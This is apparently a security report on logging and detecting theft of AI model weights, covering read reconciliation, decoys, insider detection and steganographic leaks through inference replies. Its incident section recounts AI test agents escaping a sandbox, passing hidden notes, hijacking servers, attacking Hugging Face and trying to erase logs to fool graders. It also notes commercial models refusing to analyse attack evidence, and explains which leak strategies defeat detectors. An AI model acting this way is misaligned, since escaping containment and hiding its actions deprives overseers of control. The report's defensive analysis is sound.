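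1. When the scheduler starts an inference job, it writes down the job number, the service's identity, the four servers, the model version and a time window, perhaps 15 minutes.
2. The reconciliation program works out what the load should look like. For one copy of the model, that is 500 files and 2 TB.
3. As the storage system's records arrive, the program ticks them off against the list.
4. When the window closes, it reports any reads without a job and any jobs without reads.

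A job with no recorded reads may have loaded the weights from the page cache or from another server's memory. The log may also have lost records, so the company should find out which happened.

This method suits inference because the same service loads the same files in the same way every time. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about inference servers, which do only one task, but warn that the servers' workload varies enough to hide an intruder's activity. The warning probably applies more to processor use and network traffic than to file openings, since a server doesn't need to reload its weights when demand rises.

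Research is much less predictable. Someone investigating a strange test result may not know in the morning which checkpoints they will open in the afternoon. The closest measured comparison comes from a hospital, where staff also open sensitive records for reasons nobody lists in advance. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) took a week's log of about 4.5 million accesses to patient records and looked for the reason for each one in the hospital's other data. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explained why that doctor opened the file.

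Their best rules explained over 94% of accesses on the day they tested. However, most accesses were by people who had opened the same patient's record before, which the rules accepted as an explanation. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first-time accesses, largely because the hospital recorded the doctor's name but not the nurses'. Adding more data and groups of people who work together raised this to 73%, but the looser rules also explained more of the random fake accesses that the researchers had mixed in.

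Even at 94%, up to 270,000 accesses a week would need another explanation. Having read a checkpoint before is also a poor justification for reading it again, because a researcher who has opened it many times can still steal it the next time. It would be better for researchers to declare which checkpoints a job will read, as the key service described earlier would require. The declaration has to be fairly narrow, since one that covered every checkpoint would match any read.

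Reconciliation also fails if a thief uses stolen credentials to submit a job through the scheduler, because the job appears on the list and its reads match that entry. The company then has to rely on checks on the request itself, such as a second person's approval.

### Decoy checkpoints

A decoy checkpoint is a set of files that looks like a valuable model but contains useless numbers. No job needs it, so anyone who opens it does so by mistake, out of curiosity or in search of something to steal. At the bulk storage price used earlier, a full-size 2 TB decoy would cost about $40 a month. The company could also give the decoy its own key in the key service, so that a request for the key would raise a second alarm.

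The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been testing decoys and similar tricks. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results so far and a warning that decoys can create a false sense of security. According to ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy*, attackers can recognize and avoid poorly designed decoys, and a company's own automated systems can set them off.

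In a cluster, those automated systems would include backup programs, file indexers and integrity checkers, which open everything. The obvious fix is to exempt them, but *The Exclusion Ratchet*, a 2026 study of detection rules, describes exceptions for false alarms as accumulating and persisting. A real theft that fell under an exemption would raise no alarm, so each exemption should name a single program and expire unless someone renews it.

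Decoys work best against an intruder who has to search for the weights. They do little against an employee who already knows which model is real, and nothing against someone on an inference server that has the real weights in memory.

### One theft in a million loads

Even a small error rate produces a lot of false alarms when thefts are rare. The example cluster loads its model 3,125 times a day, or 1,140,625 times a year. Suppose that one of those loads is a theft, and that a detector always catches it but also wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate loads. The company would get about 1,140 false alarms a year and one real one. The chance that a given alarm is real is

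thefts caught ÷ (thefts caught + false alarms) = 1 ÷ 1,141, or about 0.09%.

This comes to about three alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, an analyst could investigate them all in under an hour. But an analyst who has seen hundreds of false alarms in a row will expect the next one to be false too. To guard against this, the system could block each flagged load until someone has checked it. Three delayed restarts a day, among 3,125 copies, would hardly affect customers.

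A detector that judges each file opening separately would produce many more false alarms. With 500 openings per load, the same 0.1% error rate would produce about 1,560 a day. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which 10 million events a day and a 0.1% error rate produce 10,000 alerts. Grouping records into loads before judging them avoids most of these false alarms.

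Requiring two or more signals to agree reduces false alarms further. The table assumes the first signal wrongly flags 0.1% of loads, each of the others wrongly flags 1%, and each signal catches 90% of thefts.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a theft |
|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 1,141 | 90% |
| Two signals, independent | 11 | 81% |
| Three signals, independent | 0.1 | 73% |
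| Two signals that often share a cause | 342 | 81% |

In the last row, whenever the first signal is wrong, the second has a 30% chance of being wrong too. This is realistic for many pairs. A storage repair, for example, could cause reads with no job, from an unusual server, in unusual amounts, all on the same night. A good combination uses signals from systems that fail for different reasons, for example a read with no matching job and a rise in traffic leaving the building.

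*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that combining several kinds of evidence cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about six, though on artificial data. Another method in the comparison produced fewer than one a day, but only because it detected almost nothing.

### How well insider detection works

The paper wrongly describes its test data, from a collection called CERT, as coming from a real company. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) points out that the CERT data it used is synthetic and that one version contains only five malicious users. Kantchelian and colleagues explain that CERT's innocent employees behave more predictably than real ones, so a detector tested on them may appear to raise fewer false alarms than it would in practice.

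The choice of score can also mislead. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), another synthetic test, compared how well AI models detect insider threats. Two models tied at 0.80 on F1, a common score that penalizes both missed culprits and wrong accusations, but in a baseline check one wrongly flagged 2% of employees while the other wrongly flagged 81%.

The best evidence from a real company comes from Google, which has used Facade, a system that Kantchelian and colleagues describe, to look for insider threats since 2018. Facade represents each document, database table or internal service by the people who have used it, and each employee by their colleagues, such as the people they meet with or whose code they review. It gives an access a high suspicion score when the two groups have little to do with each other. Google has few recorded thefts, so it trains Facade on ordinary accesses and on artificial ones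 made by pairing an employee with something that somebody else opened.

To test it, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own area of work. One of their four targets was AI research, including source code and model weights. Meanwhile, Google's other staff were generating events at a rate of about 10 billion a year. If analysts had investigated the ten highest-scoring people each day, they would have found three or four of the 15.

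This is impressive for a company with more than 100,000 employees, but it still misses 11 or 12 attackers. The test was fairly favorable to the system. An attacker counted as caught if an analyst investigated them at all, and the volunteers were deliberately straying from their normal work, which is what Facade is designed to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade can't detect a rogue employee who takes files relevant to their own job. Facade also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, which do most of the reading in a cluster.

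An AI developer has an advantage over Google if only a few dozen people can handle the weight files directly, because ten investigations a day would cover all of them each week without any scoring. Reconciliation could cover the service accounts.

Detectors for AI agents are newer. *ADR* (2026) describes one in use at a company, where analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be real problems, 17% to be real but harmless (mostly the company's own security testers) and 49% to be false. A developer should expect a much lower share of real problems for weight theft, because most of the real problems were exposed passwords and keys, which are far more common than stolen models. The false alarms came largely from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analyzing a large codebase, and an agent doing AI research would probably have similar sessions.

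### Leaks through the model's answers

None of these signals would reveal a compromised inference server that leaks weights in its replies to customers, because the server loaded the weights legitimately and any evidence would be in the replies.

The defense by Rinberg and colleagues described earlier uses a trusted server to replay replies and find that evidence. The replay has to use the same seed, the starting value for the random numbers that pick each token.

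To make the replay possible, the company has to log five things for every reply:

- the prompt
- the reply as the customer received it
- the seed and the sampling settings
- the exact version of the model
- the version of the code that ran it

A machine outside the inference server has to write this log, since a compromised server could record a clean reply and send a different one. At the earlier estimate of 1 TB of text a day, the replies alone would take up about 600 times as much space as the access log's records of file openings. The log would also contain customers' conversations, so a thief might want to steal it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest replacing user names with temporary pseudonyms when counting suspicious tokens, but the replay still requires the text.

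The company needs to replay only a random sample of replies. If 1% of replies carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would include at least one of them 99% of the time. When prompts are short, a server can typically replay replies three to five times as fast as it can write them.

GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, the replies had only one continuation at about 95% of points and two or more at the rest.

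The verifier therefore has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced, and the number of tokens it would accept at each position limits how much the server can leak there. The server can hide nothing if only one token is acceptable, at most one bit if two are, and at most two bits if four are. The sum of these limits over a whole reply is the most that could leak without detection, however clever the attacker is.

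Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on 500 prompts. They report the false-alarm rate for their 0.5% limit inconsistently, as under 1% of tokens in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. That would be a big difference for a company, because with 500-token replies, a 1% rate means five wrongly flagged tokens per reply, while 0.01% means one token in every 20 replies.

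The limit also depends on several assumptions:

- The verifying server is honest and can't itself leak the weights.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it unnoticed.
- The attacker can't predict which replies the company will check.
- The attacker can't influence the seed.
- Every reply answers a real request, and data has no other way out.

The paper is inconsistent about the seed, because its main description of the attacker allows outside users to choose it. A company relying on this defense should generate the seeds itself.

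### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm. Raising an alarm at the first odd token would cause constant false alarms, but judging each reply separately might miss a slow leak. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a test that accumulates evidence across replies.

It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each reply, that the reply will contain a suspicious mismatch. The gambler's money after each reply is

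new total = old total × (1 + λ(A − q)).

A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The rate q is the highest plausible frequency of these mismatches on a clean server, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier replies. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A mismatch multiplies the money by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. On a clean server with a 10% mismatch rate, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. If a leak makes mismatches more frequent, the money grows, and four mismatches in a row would turn $1 into $915.

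The alarm goes off at $200. Someone who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long they play. Adding 0.5% for the chance that the company measured q badly brings the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%. This is a much stronger guarantee than an error rate per reply, which makes false alarms certain eventually. The full test averages seven such bets, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch. The stricter definitions count only mismatches where the choice of token wasn't close, because rounding rarely causes those.

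The table gives the results for two kinds of attacker, one who doesn't know the seed and a stronger one who does. The last column is for the highest leak rate tested against the stronger attacker.

| Model | Clean replies with any mismatch | Median replies until alarm, seed unknown | Leaks detected within 250 replies, seed known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 100% |
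| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% |

The test detected every leak by the weaker attacker and raised no false alarms. Against the stronger attacker, it nearly always failed on the last two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. On a clean server, both also had more of the mismatches that rounding rarely explains. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design caused the failures. If it did, the weakness would be serious, since many of the largest models use this design.

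They also tried the 2025 token classification, raising an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. That rule missed every leak by the weaker attacker and raised false alarms on at least 98% of clean reply streams. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues never recommended that alarm rule, and their limit on leakage doesn't depend on it.

The 1% guarantee holds only if the company measures q while it knows the server is clean, and if the prompts, model, hardware and software then stay the same. But customers change what they ask about, and companies often update their software. The experiments also ran one request at a time. Production servers process many together, which Rinberg and colleagues name as the most common source of rounding differences, so these servers may have more mismatches even when nothing is being stolen.

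The guarantee also covers only one monitored stream. If the example cluster monitored each of its 3,125 copies separately, the 1% limit would allow about 31 false alarms in total. If it also remeasured q and restarted the tests every week, the limit would allow about 1,600 false alarms a year, more than the detector of file loads would produce. A higher alarm threshold and more calibration data would reduce the number.

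The leaks the test missed were slow, at most about 0.05 bits per token. Leaking the full 2 TB of weights would take roughly four to six years, assuming four bytes per token and 1 TB of daily text in which every reply leaked at the highest rates tested on the last two models. The 16-fold compression discussed earlier would reduce that to three or four months, so the test still needs an egress limit and other monitoring alongside it.

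Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also note that such slow leaks could still expose small secrets. For weights, the most dangerous small secret is a decryption key, because a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key to read it. An inference server should therefore never receive a key that also opens the backups.

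## What did the logs show in real intrusions and insider thefts?

Most of the detection rates above come from tests in which researchers planted the theft and knew when it began. In a real incident, somebody has to notice the records, decide what they mean and act on them. Public accounts of four incidents give dates for at least some of these steps. The intruders took email, design documents, credentials, source code and a database rather than the weights of a frontier model, so these incidents are only proxies for weight theft. All four were also eventually discovered, and undiscovered incidents may have lasted longer.

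In the best-known leak of model weights, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. A download log could list everyone who had received the files, but each of those downloads was legitimate, and the log couldn't show which recipient passed the files on. A different watermark in each copy might have identified that recipient.

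### OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the agents searched online for the answers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report. The "package server" is a shared machine that supplies software to the test environments.

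| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| around May 26 | exchanged notes through the package server and reached the internet during training | an internal team saw an agent doing both |
| June 26 | took over the package server | nothing yet |
| June 27 | scanned the internal network | a monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
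| July 4–5 | overloaded the package server, which went down | after a second alert, responders found the takeover and took the server offline |
| July 7 | began new test runs | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | reached the internet again | nothing until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
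| July 19 | attacked OpenAI's own systems | a third alert, about unusual use of identity systems, started an investigation |
| July 20 | still had active test runs | OpenAI found the link, told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym |

The June 27 alert came a day after the agents took over the package server, so the recording and the alerting both worked. The weak point was the on-call staff's decision. They had correctly matched the scanning to an approved job, as the reconciliation program described earlier would do with a weight read. But a matching job shows only where an action came from, and staff still have to check whether the job was supposed to do it. Network scanning is common in hacking tests, which may have made the alert look harmless.

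Heavy activity on the server continued for another week, until the server failed. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the takeover if the agents had used the server less heavily. A thief who copied 500 weight files at normal speed would not have caused an outage.

Responders did much more on July 5, when they preserved the server's storage, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they had found. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages in late May, and the staff who handled the June 27 alert had linked it to the same practice. That knowledge hadn't reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

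OpenAI had deliberately given many research jobs the same credential for the package server, so a record containing only that credential could not show which agent had acted. Running 12,500 servers under one service account creates the same problem. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs on July 5 and 6.

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion partly by luck. The July 19 alert came from attacks on OpenAI's systems, and the company says those attacks played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

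OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection about a day after the alert by comparing evidence, since neither company had enough on its own. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

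At times, some of the agents also tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that reached its graders and monitors. This gives some support for keeping logs where the monitored program can't access them, though it doesn't cover attempts that nobody observed.

Afterward, OpenAI searched the models' recorded reasoning across millions of runs and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training. The records had existed all along, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It has since promised to monitor more closely.

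Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of these events, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the June 27 decision to let the run continue or the July 5 response.

The cleanup is the part of the incident most directly about weights. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the jobs using that family of research models and locked down the weights. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On July 29, it shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. A complete log of weight reads should have made that checkpoint easier to find, because someone could have searched the log for every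 job that had loaded a model in the family.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had less warning than OpenAI and responded faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses a language model to sort through security data. The system raised the alarm after connecting several events, none of which revealed the intrusion on its own. This is roughly what AU-6(3) requires.

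The date of the alarm is less clear. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week." Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Since the last known activity was on Monday, July 13, that would put detection on Saturday. The system may have flagged the intrusion over the weekend and nobody responded until Monday, which would fit both accounts. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

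According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, which is less than a weekend. All three of OpenAI's alerts fell on a Saturday or Sunday. A developer that assumes an analyst will judge an alarm within 15 minutes has to check that this is also true on weekends.

Hugging Face gave the recorded actions to AI agents, which built a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the final count at about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, in 6,280 groups, with 7,677 on July 11. At one minute per action, a person would need about 290 hours to read them all. Hugging Face says the analysis took its agents hours instead of the usual days.

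According to OpenAI, some of the agents' attempts failed. Without the outcome field that AU-3 requires, investigators in a case like this would have to treat every failed attempt as a possible loss.

The commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process real attack commands, which nearly stalled the analysis. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the evidence also stayed inside the company. An AI developer investigating a theft of its weights would have even more reason to keep the records in-house, and it should check in advance that the model it plans to use will process attack commands.

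This case gives an optimistic picture of what investigators could learn about a weight theft, for two reasons. First, the reconstruction starts on July 9, two days before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, so some of the records probably came from places where the agents had left traces, and a careful thief would leave fewer. Second, although Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail, it still could not identify the model behind the attack, or the company running that model, in its July 16 notice.

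Alarms on download volume would have helped little either. One private file the agents downloaded was 731 MB, less than a fifth the size of one weight file in the example cluster.

### The stolen key behind Storm-0558

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The group had stolen a Microsoft signing key, which let it create valid credentials for almost any mailbox in Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel, gives these dates:

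- May 15, 2023: the first known access to a mailbox, which left the first known records.
- June 15: the State Department's security team notices unusual access to its mail.
- June 16: a rule that the department wrote itself raises several alerts. Staff investigate and contact Microsoft the same day.
- June 19: the department establishes that the intruder had read six accounts.
- June 24: Microsoft disables the stolen key.
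- June 26–27: Microsoft works out how the intruder used the key and cancels the remaining credentials made with it.

Microsoft apparently disabled the key two days before it understood the key's role, which is odd, but the later date may be approximate. The Board gives it as "on or about" June 26.

The State Department's rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailbox contents. Of all the logs in these cases, it is the closest to a log of weight reads. A login log would have been much less useful because the intruder's credentials were valid. The group also sometimes connected from places near its victims, which weakened any rule based on location.

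The same intruder got into other customers' mail, but those customers had no such alarm. Microsoft provided MailItemsAccessed only with a premium license, which the State Department had bought. The Board criticized Microsoft for relying on a customer to discover the theft, and recommended that cloud providers include this kind of logging at no extra charge. An AI developer that rents storage and hasn't paid for logs of file reads is in the same position as the customers who lacked the license.

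The State Department's rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal. Staff rated the alert as moderate but investigated anyway. This limited the damage, although the intruder had already downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. OpenAI's staff faced a similarly ambiguous alert on June 27, 2026, and let the activity continue.

The intrusion may have begun before May 15. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, and May 15 is 31 days before the first alarm, so it could just be the date of the oldest surviving records. Keeping the logs longer would have shown whether the intrusion began earlier.

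Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft created it in 2016 and had planned to retire it in March 2021. Its investigators considered 46 theories, including that an insider copied the key when Microsoft created it, and had not settled on one nine months later. In September 2023, Microsoft publicly named a crash dump, a copy of a machine's memory saved after a failure, as the most likely source. The Board found that Microsoft had no logs or other evidence of the key being in a crash dump or leaving in one. Microsoft told the Board in November that its statement was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024.

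When a key is stolen, as when weights are stolen, the original keeps working and the owner sees nothing missing. Without records, it was also unclear whether the intruder had taken other keys. Crash dumps matter in an AI cluster too, because if a server fails while holding weights in main memory, a full dump could contain some of them. Someone could then copy the dump without opening a weight file.

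### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a software engineer, worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centers. The dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which sets out the prosecution's allegations.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account | recorded the transfers without noticing them |
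| May 2, 2023 | made the last of these uploads, for a total of over 1,000 files | the same |
| December 2, 2023 | uploaded more files to a second personal account, from China | detected this upload |
| December 8 | told an investigator the files were evidence of past work, and signed a statement that all copies were gone | took the statement |
| December 26 | resigned | nothing yet |
| December 29 | was still an employee | learned that Ding ran a company in China, suspended access and searched the old transfer records |

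In December 2023, Google searched its logs and found uploads Ding had made 19 months earlier, which its alarms had missed. Google had software to catch confidential files leaving its network, but Ding copied the contents into a notes program and uploaded them as new PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Converting or compressing model weights before sending them would similarly get around an alarm that looks for the original files. An alarm on the first read would avoid that problem, but it would have been hard for either that alarm or Facade to detect Ding's theft because his job included access to this material.

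The most damage may have occurred in the three weeks after the interview. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen files to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning, and therefore after signing the statement on December 8. If Google had searched the old transfer records on the day of the interview, it could have suspended Ding and called the FBI before that download. Any alarm about one person's copying should trigger a search of everything else that person has copied.

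The case also shows that comparing digital records with physical ones can fail when someone else uses an employee's badge. Google compared employees' logins with their door badge scans, and would raise an alert if the two showed the same person in different places. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on December 4, 6 and 8, while Ding was in China. Investigators discovered this only when they watched the security camera footage.

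If Google had kept its records for only 12 months, the current minimum for US federal agencies, the search on December 29, 2023 would have missed the first seven months of uploads.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on August 20 because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Transfer records can show what someone copied and when, but if a charge depends on why they copied it, prosecutors need other evidence.

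### A database theft in under an hour

The fastest of the four thefts happened on May 10, 2026. Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an attacker break into an internet-facing server and then use an AI agent for the rest of the operation. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes the agent using two stolen cloud credentials, getting a private key from a service that stores secrets, and copying a database, all within an hour. The agent sent its traffic through 11 network addresses.

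A rule that counts requests per address would have registered only a fraction of the activity at any one address. Counting per credential would have worked better, because all of the activity used just two credentials. The request for the private key would also have been a good trigger for an alarm, since it came before the agent copied the database. In an AI cluster, the equivalent would be a request for a checkpoint's decryption key.

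An hour can also be enough to copy a model, depending on the connection. At 1 Gbit/s, a thief could send out 450 GB in that time, or 90% of the example cluster's 4-bit copy. The 26-minute response estimated earlier for a cloud log would stop the thief within the hour only if the first alarm came in the first half.

### How the delays compare

The table omits the Sysdig case because that case shows how fast the attack was, not how fast the response was. It lists OpenAI's two incidents separately because taking the package server offline on July 5 ended the first. The last column gives the connection speed a thief would need to send out all 2 TB of the example cluster's weights between the first known action and containment.

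| Case | First known action to first alarm | First alarm to containment | Speed needed for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, package server | 1 day | 8 days | 21 Mbit/s |
| OpenAI, internet access from July 8 | 11 days | 1 day | 15 Mbit/s |
| Hugging Face | up to 2 days | up to 2 days (2 in total) | 93 Mbit/s |
| Storm-0558 | at least 31 days | 9 days | 4.6 Mbit/s |
| Ding | 560 days | 27 days | 0.3 Mbit/s |

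The table has no row for the theft of Microsoft's key because nobody knows when it happened. Microsoft believes, without specific evidence, that it was connected to a break-in by the same group between April and August 2021. If so, about two years passed before anyone noticed the theft.

Storm-0558 and Ding went undetected for so long because no detection rule matched the activity in the records, or because most victims didn't have the records. In OpenAI's first round, an alarm went off within a day, and the decision that followed took another eight days. Slow log delivery explains almost none of these delays, since even a slow cloud log arrives within minutes.

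None of these responses would have come in time to stop someone from sending out the weights at 1 Gbit/s, which takes 4.4 hours. With outgoing data capped at 100 GB a day, the theft would take 20 days, and OpenAI's two responses and Hugging Face's response would have come in time. If a lower cap had stretched the theft to a year, the response to Storm-0558 would also have come in time, but the response to Ding would still have come seven months too late.

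## What have AI developers and standards bodies committed to log?

The State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion because it had paid for a log of mailbox reads and written its own rule to check that log. To judge whether an AI developer would detect the theft of model weights the same way, outsiders have only what the developer has published, plus guidance and draft standards that it may not follow.

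### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which later standards and company policies use as reference points. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker and lists the minimum measures a company would probably need to stop most of its attacks, including all the measures from lower levels. RAND drew on interviews with more than 30 security and AI experts to compile the lists.

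| Level | Attacker | What it adds on recording and reviewing access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | a log of access to the weights or their storage unit, "including which account accessed them and when" |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | records of all "sensitive interactions" in a "write-but-no-edit system"; regular searches for stray copies, unless the company can prevent them |
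| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | manual checks on a sample of interactions; automated anomaly detection; a record of every authorized full copy |
| SL4 | leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | monitoring logs that are "not editable at the hardware level"; an alert for any communication outside a small set of understood patterns |
| SL5 | the most capable states, in their top-priority operations | nothing further under monitoring |

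A company could meet SL1 with less information than AU-3 requires, since SL1 mentions only the account and the time. If the servers shared one account, a log that identified only the storage unit would be almost useless.

SL2 is stricter, but it's unclear whether it covers reads by programs. RAND counts direct access to the weights, and access to code that can reach them, as sensitive interactions. It also requires a hardware security key for each interaction, or for any action more than about a minute after the user last authenticated. A server that reloads the model automatically can't touch a security key, so RAND probably wrote this requirement for people. A company could reasonably interpret SL2 as requiring it to log its engineers' access but not any of the cluster's 1.6 million daily file openings.

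From SL3 upward, even authorized staff can no longer read the weights freely on an ordinary network. They have to use an approved interface, such as one that accepts and returns text, or work on an isolated network that nothing can leave. The log can then serve as a very simple alarm, because anyone who opens a weight file elsewhere is breaking the rules. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, would have to change because they give users the full weights.

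Making a full copy at SL3 requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, for a set number of copies. The company can check its log against that number. If it has approved 3,125 running copies and the records show 3,126, someone should find the extra one.

The manual checks at SL3 are weaker protection. RAND doesn't give a sampling rate, but if reviewers checked a random 2% of sessions, a thief who needed only one session would have a 98% chance of avoiding review. SL3 would therefore rely mostly on automated detection.

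At SL4, the logs travel to a separate network through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction. This is a hardware version of the separate log server described earlier, with the same limits. Under a stricter alert rule, staff have to explain every unfamiliar pattern, then either add it to the list of legitimate patterns or treat it as a breach. RAND accepts that a company may not be able to do this for all its systems. SL4 also calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, so a company working up through the levels would meet the high-baseline AU controls only at this stage.

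SL5 adds no monitoring because it focuses on making the weights unreachable. Except for production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and nobody may work with the system alone.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some believed that SL3 would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Keeping a basic access log therefore has much broader support than protecting it with special hardware. RAND sets no retention period or alert-response deadline for any of the monitoring measures, and it describes the levels as benchmarks, not a complete standard.

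RAND's later *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists 19 controls for deployed weights, covering matters such as encryption, physical access and a central inventory of production models, but none of them is a log of reads. A company that relied on this list alone would have less logging than SL1 provides.

### A draft standard with no audit family

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it acknowledges that current best practices at frontier AI organizations fall short of that level. Its draft standard is the SP 800-53 overlay by Thiergart and colleagues, cited in earlier sections for its rules on enclaves and approvals. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard, though contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

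Version 0.1, from March 2026, has controls from ten NIST families, not including audit and accountability. Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft on June 4, and it still has 43 controls in ten families.

The first version of the SL5 overlay leaves out the audit and accountability (AU) controls because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. According to the document, SL5 is also expected to need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, which incorporates FedRAMP High. It should therefore include the AU controls, but to require a record of weight reads, it will also have to specify details that those controls leave open.

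In the meantime, a few of the draft's other controls imply some logging:

- SI-7(15), on authenticating code, requires tamper-evident logs of attestation, the process by which a chip proves its identity and the software it is running.
- PE-2(3), on entering secure areas, requires an escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance, and a log of everything the visitor does.
- SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, calls for accounting of the bandwidth that leaves a weight enclave.
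- PM-12, on insider threats, calls for closer monitoring of people with higher clearances, up to "intensive monitoring of compartmented system interactions."

The attestation log comes closest to a log of weight reads. In the draft's design, weights arrive at an AI chip encrypted and only the chip can decrypt them, so a copy taken from the server's main memory would be unusable. The important record is therefore which chips received weights they could decrypt. An attestation log could show this if the company also recorded which model it sent to each chip, but the draft doesn't require companies to do so.

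Leaving logging until later makes sense for software, because a company can set up a log server in months, while a shielded building takes years. It makes less sense for hardware, because security features have to go into a chip before its design is final, as Thiergart and colleagues themselves warn. Their list of features for AI chips includes memory isolation, encrypted links and tamper protection, but no way to record weights passing from one chip to another, and those transfers are among the hardest reads to log today. If the chips of 2028 can't record them, a later audit chapter would have to rely on software on the host server, which the draft assumes an attacker may control.

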